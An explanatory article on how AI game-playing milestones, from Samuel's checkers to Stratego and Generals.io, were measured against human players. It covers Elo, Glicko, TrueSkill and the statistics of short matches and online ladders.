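# How AI milestones in games were measured against human players and their rating systems, from checkers to StarCraft II and Stratego

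## Why games became a test of machine ability

Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have judged their programs partly by which games they could win against good human players. Checkers came first, then chess, Go, poker and, in the 2010s, video games with full-time professionals. Games offer fixed rules, undisputed results and opponents who have spent years getting good at them, a combination most tasks lack. A federation or website usually ranks the players, so a program that beats the fortieth player in the world and loses to the tenth has a rough place on a scale. Translation has no comparable scale, because readers can disagree about which of two translations is better and there is no world champion to compete against.

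Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, made an early case for testing machines with games. In *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), he listed translation, telephone routing and air traffic among the jobs a computer might do, but focused on chess. He granted that the problem was "of no importance in itself", but its moves and goal were sharply defined, it was neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and a machine could play a person, which would give "a clear measure of the machine's ability". In a more technical paper from the same period, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, he added that people generally believed skillful chess requires thinking, so a machine that played it well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their definition of thinking.

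Later researchers kept these reasons and added others. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) proposed the video game of the same name as a research problem. It argued that game designers set the difficulty for human players, so a researcher cannot quietly tune the problem to suit an algorithm. It also valued games as simulations, because a laboratory can run many copies at once and a program that learns by trial and error needs many tries.

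The obvious weakness of this measure is that it covers only one game. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, warns that when a machine does something only a very clever person could do, people tend to assume it would be clever at other things too, as a person would be. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the fruit fly of AI, meaning a convenient subject from which researchers could learn something general. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. His complaint was fair for chess, where much of the gain came from faster hardware. It applies less well to Go, where the methods used for chess worked poorly and researchers had to develop others that they could then apply to other games.

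### Samuel's checkers program

The first program to do well against people at a serious game was the checkers player that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) wanted a game with no known procedure that guarantees a win or a draw. Checkers met this condition until 2007, when a Canadian team proved that perfect play leads to a draw. He also wanted a definite goal, known rules, existing knowledge against which to test progress, and many people who knew the game well enough to understand what the program did. Playing against people made the work more interesting and helped to convince those who doubted that machines could learn. He preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules left him more time to work on how the program learned.

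The program chose its moves by *search*, or looking ahead. It listed every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on for at least three moves. It scored each final position with a weighted sum of features such as the difference in pieces and how freely each side could move. It then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that it would always pick the highest and its opponent the lowest. When it looks ahead one move and one reply, it plays the move *m* that maximizes the minimum, over all replies *r*, of the score *s*(*m*, *r*). Suppose move A leads to +8 or −5 depending on the reply, and move B to +2 or +1. The program plays B, because a competent opponent would answer A with the reply worth −5.

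To find good weights, Samuel had the program play against itself, which researchers now call *self-play*. After each move, one copy, Alpha, compared its earlier score for a position with the score that further play and search now produced, and adjusted its weights. The other copy, Beta, kept its weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had three black marks for losing, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a crude way to keep learning when small adjustments stopped helping. After 28 such games, the program was close to what people described as "a better-than-average player". An early learning version had already appeared on television in February 1956.

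Samuel's checkers program was better than the average player but far from the best. Samuel (1967), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported that the world champion, W. F. Hellman, played the program in 1965, winning all four games by mail and drawing one hurried game across the board. Yet many people already believed that computers had mastered checkers, because of a single exhibition win over Robert Nealey in the early 1960s. This was an early example of how little one game against one opponent proves.

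### Why researchers kept changing games

Computers took decades to reach championship strength in games, then did so in several at almost the same time. In late July 1997, a conference in Providence, Rhode Island, brought together leading programs for backgammon, bridge, checkers, chess, Go, Othello and Scrabble. The organizer, Matthew Ginsberg, told Science News (1997) that ten years earlier no computer had come close to championship level in any of them. By 1997, computers had the edge over people in several.

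A game is less useful as a test after a program has won it. If every serious program beats every human, a win over a human no longer shows which method is better. Vinyals and colleagues say the next game should lie beyond current methods in at least one respect. Each move to a harder game followed that rule and added a specific new difficulty.

Go was harder for computers than chess. Chess programs combined deep search with a quick formula for scoring positions. A typical Go position offers about 250 moves, against about 35 in chess, and nobody found a quick formula for who is ahead, so Go programs built like chess programs stayed at amateur level. Progress came first from Monte Carlo tree search, a method introduced in 2006 that samples possible continuations instead of trying them all. A decade later, DeepMind combined it with neural networks in its program AlphaGo. Shogi, or Japanese chess,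 also took a long time. Captured pieces can return to the board, which makes the game much larger than chess, and in 2001 specialists still expected championship play to be a few decades away. Programs overtook the best players in about 2017.

Checkers, chess and Go are games of *perfect information*, in which both players see the whole state of the game. Poker is a game of *imperfect information*, because each player holds cards that the others cannot see. As Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, the right move in a perfect-information game is the one that leads to the most valuable position, but in poker the value of a move also depends on what the player would have done with other cards. If a player makes large bets only with strong hands, opponents learn to fold and the bets earn little. Large bets earn more if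 the player sometimes bluffs, but the player must bluff in the right proportion and at unpredictable moments.

Hidden information also makes the search larger. In Texas hold'em, the most studied form of poker, an opponent can hold any of 1,326 hands, few enough for a program to reason about all of them. Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. It allows more than 10<sup>33</sup> arrangements, too many for the methods that had worked for poker.

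The video games added speed and length. In StarCraft II, two players build economies and armies simultaneously on a map that each sees only in part. Dota 2 sets two teams of five against each other, also with most of the map hidden. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI's program made about 20,000 decisions in a typical game, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game and 150 in a Go game. Amateurs could still beat the best StarCraft programs in 2017, which was part of what attracted Vinyals and colleagues to the game. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), were drawn to Stratego partly because it is slow. It combines a huge amount of hidden information with the deliberate, turn-by-turn decisions of a board game, whereas the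 video games reward quick, instinctive ones.

Most of these games are *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one side wins, the other loses. This is also true between the two teams in Dota 2, though teammates cooperate. Hanabi is an exception, a card game in which the players build stacks together and share one score. Zero-sum games suit self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself, because each copy has exactly the opposite goal and improves as fast as the program does. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned from about 1.5 million games against itself, more than any human opponent could have played.

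### The milestones and their human yardsticks

In order of date, the main contests were these.

| Game | System | Year | Strongest human opponent | Type of measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Chinook (University of Alberta) | 1994 | Marion Tinsley, world champion | Match | Six draws, then Tinsley withdrew through illness |
| Chess | Deep Blue (IBM) | 1997 | Garry Kasparov, world champion | Match | Won 3½–2½ |
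| Othello | Logistello (Michael Buro) | 1997 | Takeshi Murakami, world champion | Match | Won 6–0 |
| Backgammon | TD-Gammon (Gerald Tesauro, IBM) | 1998 | Malcolm Davis, world champion | Match of 100 games | Lost by eight points |
| Scrabble | Maven (Brian Sheppard) | 1998 | World champion Joel Sherman and runner-up Matt Graham, as a team | Match | Won 6–3 |
| Go | AlphaGo (DeepMind) | 2016 | Lee Sedol; Ke Jie a year later | Match | Won 4–1; then 3–0 |
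| Two-player poker | Libratus (Carnegie Mellon University) | 2017 | Four professionals | Winnings per hand | Won |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | 2019 | OG, the world champion team | Match | Won 2–0 under reduced rules |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar (DeepMind) | 2019 | Players on the public ladder | Ladder rank | Grandmaster, the top league |
| Stratego | DeepNash (DeepMind) | 2022 | Ranked players on the Gravon website | Ladder rank | Third place |
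| Stratego | Ataraxos (Carnegie Mellon, MIT and others) | 2025 | Pim Niemeijer, four times world champion | Match of 20 games | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws |

A match between a program and a named champion gives a result that readers understand at once. A *ladder*, an online ranking that pairs players of similar strength and updates their standing after every game, tests the program against many people, few of whom are champions. Poker players are measured by their average winnings per hand, and it takes a great many hands for luck to cancel out.

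Because backgammon uses dice, the result of a match can be a badly misleading measure of skill. In 1979 the program BKG 9.8 beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa, by seven points to one. Its author, Hans Berliner, analyzed the moves and concluded that Villa had played better. Villa had found the correct play almost every time, while the program had missed it in eight of 73 positions where it had a real choice. In 1998 a match may instead have understated a program's skill. TD-Gammon lost narrowly to Malcolm Davis, but Davis and the program's developer, Gerald Tesauro, both analyzed the games and reached similar conclusions, that the program had perhaps played better than any human apart from one disastrous decision to raise the stakes. Chess and Go have no dice, so a short match is better evidence of skill, though six games is still a small sample.

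Games also differ in how they rank human players. Chess has had international tournaments for more than a century, and the Elo system uses the results to rate every serious player, from about 800 for a beginner to about 2400 for a professional. Go has professional players and dedicated schools in East Asia, but Plaat notes that it has no official world ranking. When Lee Sedol played his match, he was widely considered one of the four or so best players. Poker has many professionals but no official rating of strength. Their reputations rest on money won, which depends on luck and their choice of opponents as well as skill.

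In games that support professionals, beating one is a clear sign of a machine's ability. Dota 2's 2019 championship had a prize pool of more than $35 million, and the people who compete for that kind of money practice full-time. In checkers, by contrast, the human standard was for a long time more or less one player, Tinsley, a mathematics professor who lost only seven games in a 45-year career.

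Stratego has so few experts that the same names recur. Sokota and colleagues mention that only George Franka has played in every world championship since 1997, and that Niemeijer has spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. They also cite Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, on how much their match format handicapped Ataraxos. De Boer had earlier advised DeepMind and is a co-author of the paper by Perolat and colleagues. This doesn't make Niemeijer a weak opponent, but third place on a Stratego website is third among far fewer people than third place in chess would be.

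The human standard used to judge programs can also change. In the 1980s two Othello programs, Iago and Bill, were each reputed to be about as good as the world's best players. Iago's reputation rested largely on predicting 59 percent of experts' moves, although it had lost both of its games against world-class opponents. Bill had won a single game against the highest-rated American. Before Logistello's 1997 match, Michael Buro tested it against Bill and found that Bill was about as strong as a version of Logistello that looked only three moves ahead, which was mediocre by the human standards of 1997. He attributed the discrepancy to considerable improvement among human players in the intervening decade and to unreliable measurements behind the early claims.

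## Elo ratings and the systems that followed

Bill's single win over the highest-rated American was weak evidence of the program's strength. Better evidence requires many results against opponents of varying strength, and a way to combine them into one number. Several chess federations had rating systems by the 1950s, but their formulas were based largely on rules of thumb. In 1959 the United States Chess Federation put Arpad Elo, a physics professor, in charge of a committee to improve its system. *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978) describes the system he designed, which borrows from the theory of errors in physical measurement. The American federation has used it since 1960, and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, since 1970.

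### Expected scores and updates

An Elo rating is useful only in comparison with another. If player A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and player B has *R*<sub>B</sub>, then A's expected score against B is

*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so the expected score is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. It is 0.5 when the ratings are equal and about 0.91, or odds of ten to one, for a player who leads by 400 points. When a player rated 1800 faces one rated 1600, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10<sup>−0.5</sup> is about 0.316. The higher-rated player's expected score is therefore 1/1.316, or about 0.76.

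After the game, each player's rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (actual score − expected score)

With *K* = 20, the 1800 player gains 20 × (1 − 0.76), about 5 points, for a win and loses 20 × 0.76, about 15 points, for a defeat. A draw loses the player about 5 points. If this player wins 76 of every 100 games and loses the rest, the gains and losses cancel out. A player who does better gains rating points until the forecasts match the results.

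*K* determines how much the latest games count relative to earlier ones. A large *K* lets the rating follow an improving player quickly but also makes it fluctuate more with luck. FIDE's current regulations (2023) set *K* at 40 for newcomers until they have played 30 games and for under-18s rated below 2300. Other players have a *K* of 20 until they reach 2400, and 10 from then on.

The curve comes from Elo's assumption that a player's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 200 points for everyone. An 1800 player therefore performs between 1600 and 2000 about two thirds of the time. The chance that a 1600 player performs better than an 1800 player in a given game is again about 24%. FIDE still takes expected scores from a table based on Elo's bell curve. The formula above uses the slightly different logistic curve, which is easier to calculate.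 Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, shows that the logistic curve follows exactly if performances vary according to the Gumbel distribution, which is somewhat lopsided. He also points out that giving every player the same spread is restrictive, since stronger players may well be steadier.

The forecasts are still fairly accurate. Elo compared expected and actual scores for 1,514 entries in the U.S. Open tournaments of 1973 to 1975, each of twelve rounds. On a bell curve, 68.2% of the differences should fall within one standard deviation, and 68.7% did. Elo was testing his own system, but Berg's much larger set of 2.1 million games between players rated above 2000 also showed only modest errors.

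### From a score to a rating gap

The same formula also works backwards. If one side scores a fraction *p* against the other, the rating gap between them is

*D* = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(*p* / (1 − *p*))

An 80% score has odds of 4 to 1, so the formula gives a rating gap of 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 4, or about 241 points. The table gives more examples, alongside the gaps in FIDE's bell-curve table. The last column shows how much the formula's gap changes if one win in a 100-game match becomes a loss.

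| Score | Gap by the formula | Gap in the FIDE table | Effect of one game in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 80% | 241 | 240 | 11 |
| 85% | 301 | 296 | 13 |
| 95% | 512 | 470 | 34 |
| 99% | 798 | 677 | 122 |
| 100% | no finite value | 800, by convention | – |

Up to a score of about 85%, the two curves hardly differ and a single game matters little. Near 100%, either the choice of curve or one lost game can change the estimated rating gap by more than 100 points. The gap depends on the ratio of wins to losses, and when there are hardly any losses, one more or less changes that ratio greatly. Two losses in 100 games give a gap of 676 points, one loss gives 798, and with no losses the gap cannot be calculated. If there are no draws, a player whose true expected score is 99% will get through 100 games without a loss about 37% of the time. A perfect score therefore shows that the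 winner is much stronger, but not by how much.

The Elo formula gives no finite rating to a newcomer who wins every game, so FIDE adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 before calculating a first rating. Someone who beats five opponents rated 1800 then counts as scoring six out of seven, which gives a gap of about 309 points and a first rating of 2109. The imaginary draws are arbitrary, and where time allows it is better to find opponents of intermediate strength. Two measured gaps of 400 points are much more reliable than one gap of 800 that rests on a single lost game.

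### No natural zero, no meaning outside the pool

Elo set 2000 as the level of a strong club player because American chess already used that convention, and he chose a range high enough that no rating would fall below zero. Forecasts depend only on the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them. For the same reason, a player rated 2400 is not twice as good as one rated 1200, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10.

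Ratings can be compared only within one *rating pool*, the set of players linked by games against one another. If two islands both start their players at 1500 and never play each other, the average on each stays near 1500, even if everyone on one island could beat everyone on the other. Games between the islands would start to correct this, and Elo describes how a few linking players can be enough. At the 1972 Brazilian championship, only six of the nineteen players had FIDE ratings. The six averaged about 2318, and their scores put them about 102 points above the field as a whole, so Elo set the average of the field at 2216 and rated the other thirteen from there. If the six had all played below their usual strength, the other thirteen would have been rated too high.

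Ratings in a pool can also drift, so that the same number stands for a different strength ten years later. Elo was mainly worried about deflation. A child who enters at 1200, improves to 1800 and retires at 1700 leaves with 500 more points than on arrival, and those points came from opponents who may not have got any worse. In his U.S. Open data, the 246 juniors gained an average of 18 points, while the 926 adults lost about 3. Elo compared the administrator's task to managing a currency, where too few new points in circulation push everyone's rating down. Remedies include a higher *K* for young players and bonus points for exceptional results. *The origin and accuracy of ELO rating* (Levanzov, 2026) still discusses underrated juniors, nearly fifty years after Elo's book.

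Rating drift is hard to distinguish from a real change in players' strength. According to 2025 lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, 31 players were rated above 2700, down from more than 50 before the pandemic. The notes give deflation as a possible explanation. The rating list alone cannot show whether this is correct, because ratings measure only differences between players.

### Systems that came later

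Elo's update processes games one at a time, in order. The alternative is to find the ratings that best fit a whole set of results. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model for this in 1952. Each player has a strength γ, and A beats B with probability γ<sub>A</sub> / (γ<sub>A</sub> + γ<sub>B</sub>). Writing γ as 10<sup>*R*/400</sup> turns this into the Elo formula. Fitting the model means choosing the strengths that make the observed results most probable. With those strengths, each player's expected total score equals their actual total score.

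Elo used a closely related method on nine masters of the mid-nineteenth century, who had played 342 games against one another. He started all nine at the same rating, calculated a new one for each from his score and his opponents' ratings, and repeated the calculation with the new ratings until they settled. Howard Staunton had won 59% of his games and Adolf Anderssen only 51%, but Anderssen was rated 44 points higher because he had faced much stronger opponents. Paul Morphy was rated 143 points above the next-highest player.

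*Bradley-Terry fitting* needs no *K* or starting ratings, and the order of the games does not matter. It suits computer programs because a finished program's strength does not change between games. It is cruder for people because it gives each player one strength for the whole period, and Elo admitted that his sixteen-year span was too long for the masters' ratings to have a clear meaning. It also has the problems described above. A player who wins every game has no finite rating, and the rating difference between two groups that have never played each other is undetermined.

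An Elo rating does not show whether it rests on five games or five thousand. Mark Glickman, a statistician at Harvard, addressed this with the *Glicko* system, which he has placed in the public domain on his website, *Glicko Ratings*. Each player has a rating and a *rating deviation*, which measures how uncertain the rating is. The deviation shrinks as the player plays and grows again during a long absence. A player's rating changes more after each game when it is uncertain, and a result against an opponent with an uncertain rating counts for less. The formula for the expected score multiplies the rating gap by a factor that falls as the opponent's deviation rises. The 1800 player from the earlier example expects 76% against a well-established 1600 player. Against a newcomer at 1600 with the usual starting deviation of 350, the factor is about 0.67 and the expected score only 68%, because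 the newcomer might be much stronger than 1600. A later version, Glicko-2, adds a third number that measures how erratic the player's results have been.

Neither system can handle a team game directly. Microsoft Research developed *TrueSkill* for its Xbox Live service, where each side may have several players. It describes each player's skill by a bell curve that starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3. The model assumes that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances and that the team with the larger sum wins. After a match, the winners' ratings rise and the losers' fall, with the largest changes for players whose skill is least certain. Players are often ranked by the mean minus three standard deviations, which starts at zero, so newcomers have to earn a higher rank by playing.

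A team result contains little information about any one member. *Deep Neural Networks for Optimal Team Composition* (Sapienza, Goyal and Ferrara, 2018) gives 46 matches as the average needed to estimate a player's TrueSkill reliably in a game like Dota 2. Of the 1.8 million players in its 2015 data, only 87,155 met that threshold and passed the paper's other checks.

They used TrueSkill because Valve, the publisher of Dota 2, did not release players' *match-making ratings*, or MMR, match by match. Online games use MMR to pair players, and in Dota 2 it also takes account of the strength of teammates and opponents and carries an uncertainty that falls with play. Unlike a federation's rating, MMR is meant to give both sides a fair chance of winning. A strong player on a ladder therefore meets stronger opponents until wins and losses roughly balance, so a win rate of 55% can belong to a beginner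 or a professional. This pairing also helps measurement, because a rating gap is easiest to estimate from games between near-equals.

Stratego has its own rating system, devised by Hermann Kleier. Perolat and colleagues used it when they placed DeepNash on the Gravon website, and they describe it as working like Elo's, with win probability depending on the difference in rating. It differs from Elo's in how it weights old games. In *An Accurate Stratego Rating System*, Gravon member psychicwarrior (2010) asked for recent results to count more. The site's administrator replied that they already did, and listed the weights of his own tournament results. A result from the previous year had 83% of its full weight, one from two years before had 52%, and one from five years before had 2%.

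The choice of formula can also reverse the order of two players on Gravon. The site's *Statistics for kobe*, a record of one member's games, lists every opponent's rating under both Kleier and WSC, a formula that gives more weight to recent play. Two of the opponents are kaix, rated 2974 on the Kleier scale and 1472 on the WSC scale, and brass, rated 2300 and 1956. Kaix is 674 points ahead of brass on the Kleier scale but 484 behind on the WSC scale.

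Go players traditionally measure strength by handicap. Amateurs start with *kyu* grades, which count down to 1 kyu, then move to *dan* grades, which count up from 1 dan. The difference in grade between two amateurs is roughly the number of stones the weaker player may put on the board before the game to make it even. This avoids the problem of lopsided scores. If two players are five grades apart, the stronger would win every ordinary game, but with a five-stone handicap both can win, and the results show whether five is the right number. Chess has no such ready-made unit. Elo wrote that only a very large set of experimental matches, not theory, could establish how many rating points a pawn or knight handicap equals.

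A stone is worth more Elo points between strong players, who rarely waste an advantage, than between beginners, so national associations that want a numerical rating have to stretch the scale to fit the grades. Professional dan grades, from 1 to 9, are a separate and much narrower scale. Professionals keep a grade once they earn it, so a nine-dan professional may be the best player in the world or a former champion long past his peak.

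### Where the assumptions fail

All of these ratings place players on a single scale where gaps add up. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, then A must be 400 above C and should score about 91% against C. This fails when styles clash and A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The predictions are also less accurate across large gaps. Berg found that human players do somewhat better against much stronger opponents than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that ratings contain errors, so the largest gaps on a list tend to be exaggerated. FIDE makes a similar allowance by counting any gap above 400 points as 400 for players rated below 2650. A 2600 player who beats a 1900 player gains 0.8 points under this rule instead of 0.1.

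In nearly 100,000 games between chess programs rated above 2900, Berg found that favorites did better than the Elo formula predicts, whereas human favorites do worse. In his model, a 3400-rated program playing White against a 3200-rated one performs as if it were rated 119 points higher. No single curve fits both programs and people, so adding up many rating gaps between programs is an unreliable way to estimate how the strongest one would do against people.

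A rating also assumes that a player's strength stays constant while it is being measured. Elo compared rating a player to finding the position of a cork on choppy water with a meter stick waving in the wind. Children improve between tournaments, and an adult's strength can change within an evening. Sapienza, Peng and Ferrara (2018), in *Performance Dynamics and Success in Online Games*, found that Dota 2 players' counts of kills, assists and deaths rose by almost 10% over a run of consecutive matches. The rise vanished when the researchers shuffled the order of the matches. They suggest that some of it may come from people stopping after a good match, but warming up probably plays a part too. A program that its developers no longer change meets the assumption better than any person does, but one still in training does not, so each version needs its own rating.

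Lastly, the ratings have to explain the results, apart from chance. Chess ratings leave out who moves first, an omission that Glickman has criticized and that the free chess site Lichess also makes. Berg estimated the advantage of playing white at about 35 points for people and 39 for programs. This advantage evens out over many games with alternating colors, but it can matter in a short match. The expected score also doesn't show how many games are drawn. A score of 76% in 100 games may mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws, and evenly matched players above 2500 draw about half their games. In team games, adding up the strengths of five players leaves out how well they play together.

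Gravon's administrator trusted Kleier's ratings for live tournaments, where the organizers know who is playing and everyone uses the same clock. But on the website, he wrote, two or three people might sit behind one screen, some players were only trying out new setups, and, most important, players could pick their opponents. To address the last problem, Gravon dropped members from its yearly ranking unless at least one in three of their games was against an opponent of adequate strength.

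## How a machine is placed on a human scale

A program has no rating on a human scale until its games connect it to rated players. Researchers make this connection in three ways. Some arrange a match with a champion, as IBM and DeepMind did. Others put the program on a public ladder, where it plays whoever is online. Others connect it indirectly, by having it play programs, such as chess engines, whose strength against people has already been estimated.

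A match tests the program against one very strong person who badly wants to win, but champions seldom have time for more than a few games. A ladder provides hundreds of games against a wide range of people, some of whom are tired, careless or trying out something new. Games against other programs are easy to run and need no human players, but any error in those programs' ratings carries over into the rating of the program being tested.

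### What a short match proves

One way to judge a match result is to calculate how often an equally strong player would do at least as well, which is called a *binomial test*. If two players are equal and never draw, each game is like a coin toss. The chance of winning at least *k* games out of *n* is then the number of ways to do so, divided by the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible sequences of results. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Of the 32 possible sequences of five games, five contain exactly one loss and one contains none, so an equal player would do at least that well in 6/32, or 19%, of matches. An equal team would match OpenAI Five's 2–0 win over OG 25% of the time.

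The table gives the same chance for other scores, along with the 95% confidence interval for the true win rate. The intervals allow for luck in either direction, so they are slightly stricter than the middle column.

| Score | Chance that an equal player does at least as well | Win rates that fit the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | 25% | 16–100% |
| 4–1 | 19% | 28–99% |
| 5–0 | 3% | 48–100% |
| 16–4 | 0.6% | 56–94% |
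| 32–18 | 3% | 49–77% |

By convention, researchers call one side stronger only if an equally matched player would have less than a 5% chance of doing at least as well. In a five-game match, only a 5–0 score meets that standard, and a program that wins 80% of its games would score 5–0 only about a third of the time. Smaller advantages take far longer matches to detect. A program rated 100 points above its opponent should score about 64%, and it would need about 80 games to have a four-in-five chance of meeting the standard.

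Draws give even less evidence of which player is stronger. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. An equally strong player would win at least two of the three decisive games half the time. People still took such results seriously because they could combine them with other evidence, such as expert analysis of the moves or AlphaGo's later win over Ke Jie.

### A longer match, and an opponent who learns

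A recent match in Fog of War chess was long enough to pass the test. In this variant, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. Chess.com listed about 19,000 active players of the variant in April 2025. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) tested their program Obscuro against people in two stages, reported in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*.

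Obscuro first played 117 games against people with chess.com ratings between 1450 and 2006. Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 of these because of disconnections, opponents who left early and opponents who were clearly losing on purpose. Obscuro won 97 of the other 100. The exclusions matter little, since the program would have scored 83% even if all 17 had counted as losses.

Obscuro's 97% score is difficult to convert into a rating. By the Elo formula, it corresponds to a lead of about 604 points over the opponents. Obscuro would therefore be rated about 2050 if every opponent had been rated 1450, and about 2610 if every opponent had been rated 2006. The best human player was rated 2318, between the two. The 100 games showed that Obscuro was much stronger than good amateurs, but not whether it was stronger than everyone.

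In August 2024 Obscuro played 20 games against that top-ranked player and won 16–4. An equally strong player would win at least 16 games in 0.6% of such matches. Zhang and Sandholm report 1.2% because their test also counts equally lopsided defeats. The score implies a lead of about 241 rating points, but it is consistent with leads from 44 to about 490. The match is good evidence that Obscuro was stronger, but it gives only a rough idea of how much stronger.

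Both percentages assume that the games are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds in the next. This is rarely quite true with a human opponent. The match took place over two days, ten games a day, so the champion had a night to study the first ten. A person can win several games by finding one weakness, or lose several by being tired or discouraged. In either case, 20 games provide less information than 20 independent games would. As an extreme example, if the games had come in pairs and both games in a pair always had the same result, the match would amount to ten independent results. The score of 16–4 would become 8–2, which an equal player would match or beat 5.5% of the time.

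Adaptation also changes what the match measures. If a champion loses the first five games, works out how to beat the program and wins the next five, the score is 5–5 and the binomial test finds no difference, even though the champion went from being the likely loser to the likely winner during the match.

Obscuro may be vulnerable to this kind of study because it varies its play so little. It chooses among at most three moves in any position, and in some it allows only one. This limit made it stronger against other programs. It scored 70% in 1,000 games against a version without the limit, but that version could not learn from one game to the next. Two days showed that the champion could not quickly find a way to exploit the program, but they are little evidence of what a month of practice would do.

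### Two months on a ladder

A ladder gives people more time to adapt and researchers many more games. DeepMind used ladders to test AlphaStar and DeepNash. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) gives an unusually complete example. Generals.io is a browser game in which two players spread armies across a grid and try to capture each other's general. They see only their own cells and the cells next to them, and a turn lasts half a second.

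Straka and colleagues ran their program on the public one-on-one ladder from April 8 to June 8, 2026, without changing it during that time. It used two accounts to collect games faster. The site's matchmaker chose its opponents, so it could not pick easy ones, as members could on Gravon. The researchers left out games between their own two accounts and nearly all unrated games.

The program won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%, but this figure depends on who was online. The site shows each player's rating as a number of stars. The program won 88% of its games against people below 80 stars and 70% against those with at least 100, and it played more than twice as many games against the weaker group.

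The program also came first in all ten of the site's weekly rankings, by 2.7 to 20.4 stars. Straka and colleagues point out that the weekly results are not independent, since each week's rating builds on the last. Like TrueSkill rankings, the stars favor players who play a lot. The program had played 1,147 games, the most among the ten highest-rated players, and the next most active had played 403.

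The researchers therefore rebuilt the ratings themselves. They collected all 173,776 ranked games played by 14,616 players over the two months and merged the accounts of people who had confirmed using more than one. They gave everyone the same starting rating and replayed the results in order. The program came first under both Elo and OpenSkill, the system behind the site's stars, with all the settings they tried.

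A lead in a recalculated list can still be luck, because among thousands of players somebody is usually on a winning streak. To allow for this, Straka and colleagues built 20,000 artificial histories by drawing whole days at random, with repeats, from the 62 real ones. They drew whole days to keep together games that may have influenced one another. For each history they recalculated the Elo ratings and checked whether any other player caught up with the program. The results depended heavily on the value of *K* in the Elo formula.

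| Elo setting | Program's lead over the next player | Chance that someone else is at least as high | Same, counting only players with 100 games or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K* = 10 | 154 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| *K* = 20 | 137 | 6% | 3% |
| *K* = 40 | 156 | 25% | 11% |

The lead is about the same in all three rows, but at *K* = 40 a rating reflects only about the last ten games, so a short winning streak can lift another player to the top. Straka and colleagues write that the program is the strongest player with over 95% confidence under five of six rating methods. That count uses the last column, which includes only players with at least 100 games, a minimum they chose after seeing the data. They also tried a rule under which ratings become less certain when people stop playing. Among the same players, this lowered the probability that the program was the best from 98–99% to 65–72% under OpenSkill.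 Most of the fall comes from uncertainty about people who had not played recently, not from evidence that they were better.

The direct records against the two highest-rated people are easier to interpret. The program beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67. A player of equal strength would have less than a one in 10<sup>14</sup> chance of doing that well, and allowing for some dependence between games would not change the conclusion that the program was stronger. Mithraaaa had 256 games to find a weakness, and every game was public, yet the program won 74% of them.

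The record against the second player, shimatetsu, is weaker evidence. The program won 32–18, a score that an equal player would match or beat about 3% of the time. But that total includes eight games played in September, after the planned two months, and the program won seven of them. At the end of the two months the score was 25–17, which an equal player would match or beat about 14% of the time. Adding games after seeing the score makes the binomial test less reliable, because people are more likely to stop when the score looks good.

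The ladder could not measure how far ahead the program was, because a rating settles only against opponents of similar strength, and none of the program's opponents had more than 109 stars. Straka and colleagues estimated from its results that it would win half its games against an imaginary opponent with 132 stars. When they used only its games against people with 90 stars or more, the estimate was 123, with an uncertainty range of 108 to 217.

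An agent can also reach a high ladder rank despite a weakness that only some players know how to exploit. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, a web account of the same project, describes an earlier version that attacked almost constantly. It climbed into the top 100 because most of its opponents did not know how to defend and build a lasting advantage, although players who did could beat it.

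### Ratings by way of other programs

Chess researchers usually estimate a program's human rating indirectly, from its results against engines. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveyed how papers on chess-playing language models estimate strength. It calls rated games against people on a live platform the gold standard, because they place the model on the same scale as human players, but found that automated opponents were far more common. If an engine has a human rating of 2400 and a program scores 50% against it, the program is also rated 2400. This works only if the engine's rating is right and the program's strength against engines carries over to people.

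The usual opponent is Stockfish, a free chess engine far stronger than any person. Researchers weaken it by limiting how many moves ahead it looks (its search depth), how many positions it examines or how long it searches, or by choosing one of its built-in skill levels. None of these settings has a fixed human rating. For *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025), Cerioli, Lee and Servedio wanted Stockfish games at roughly the level of top human players and beyond. They note that no method of converting search depth into an Elo rating is universally accepted, so they relied on earlier rough estimates.

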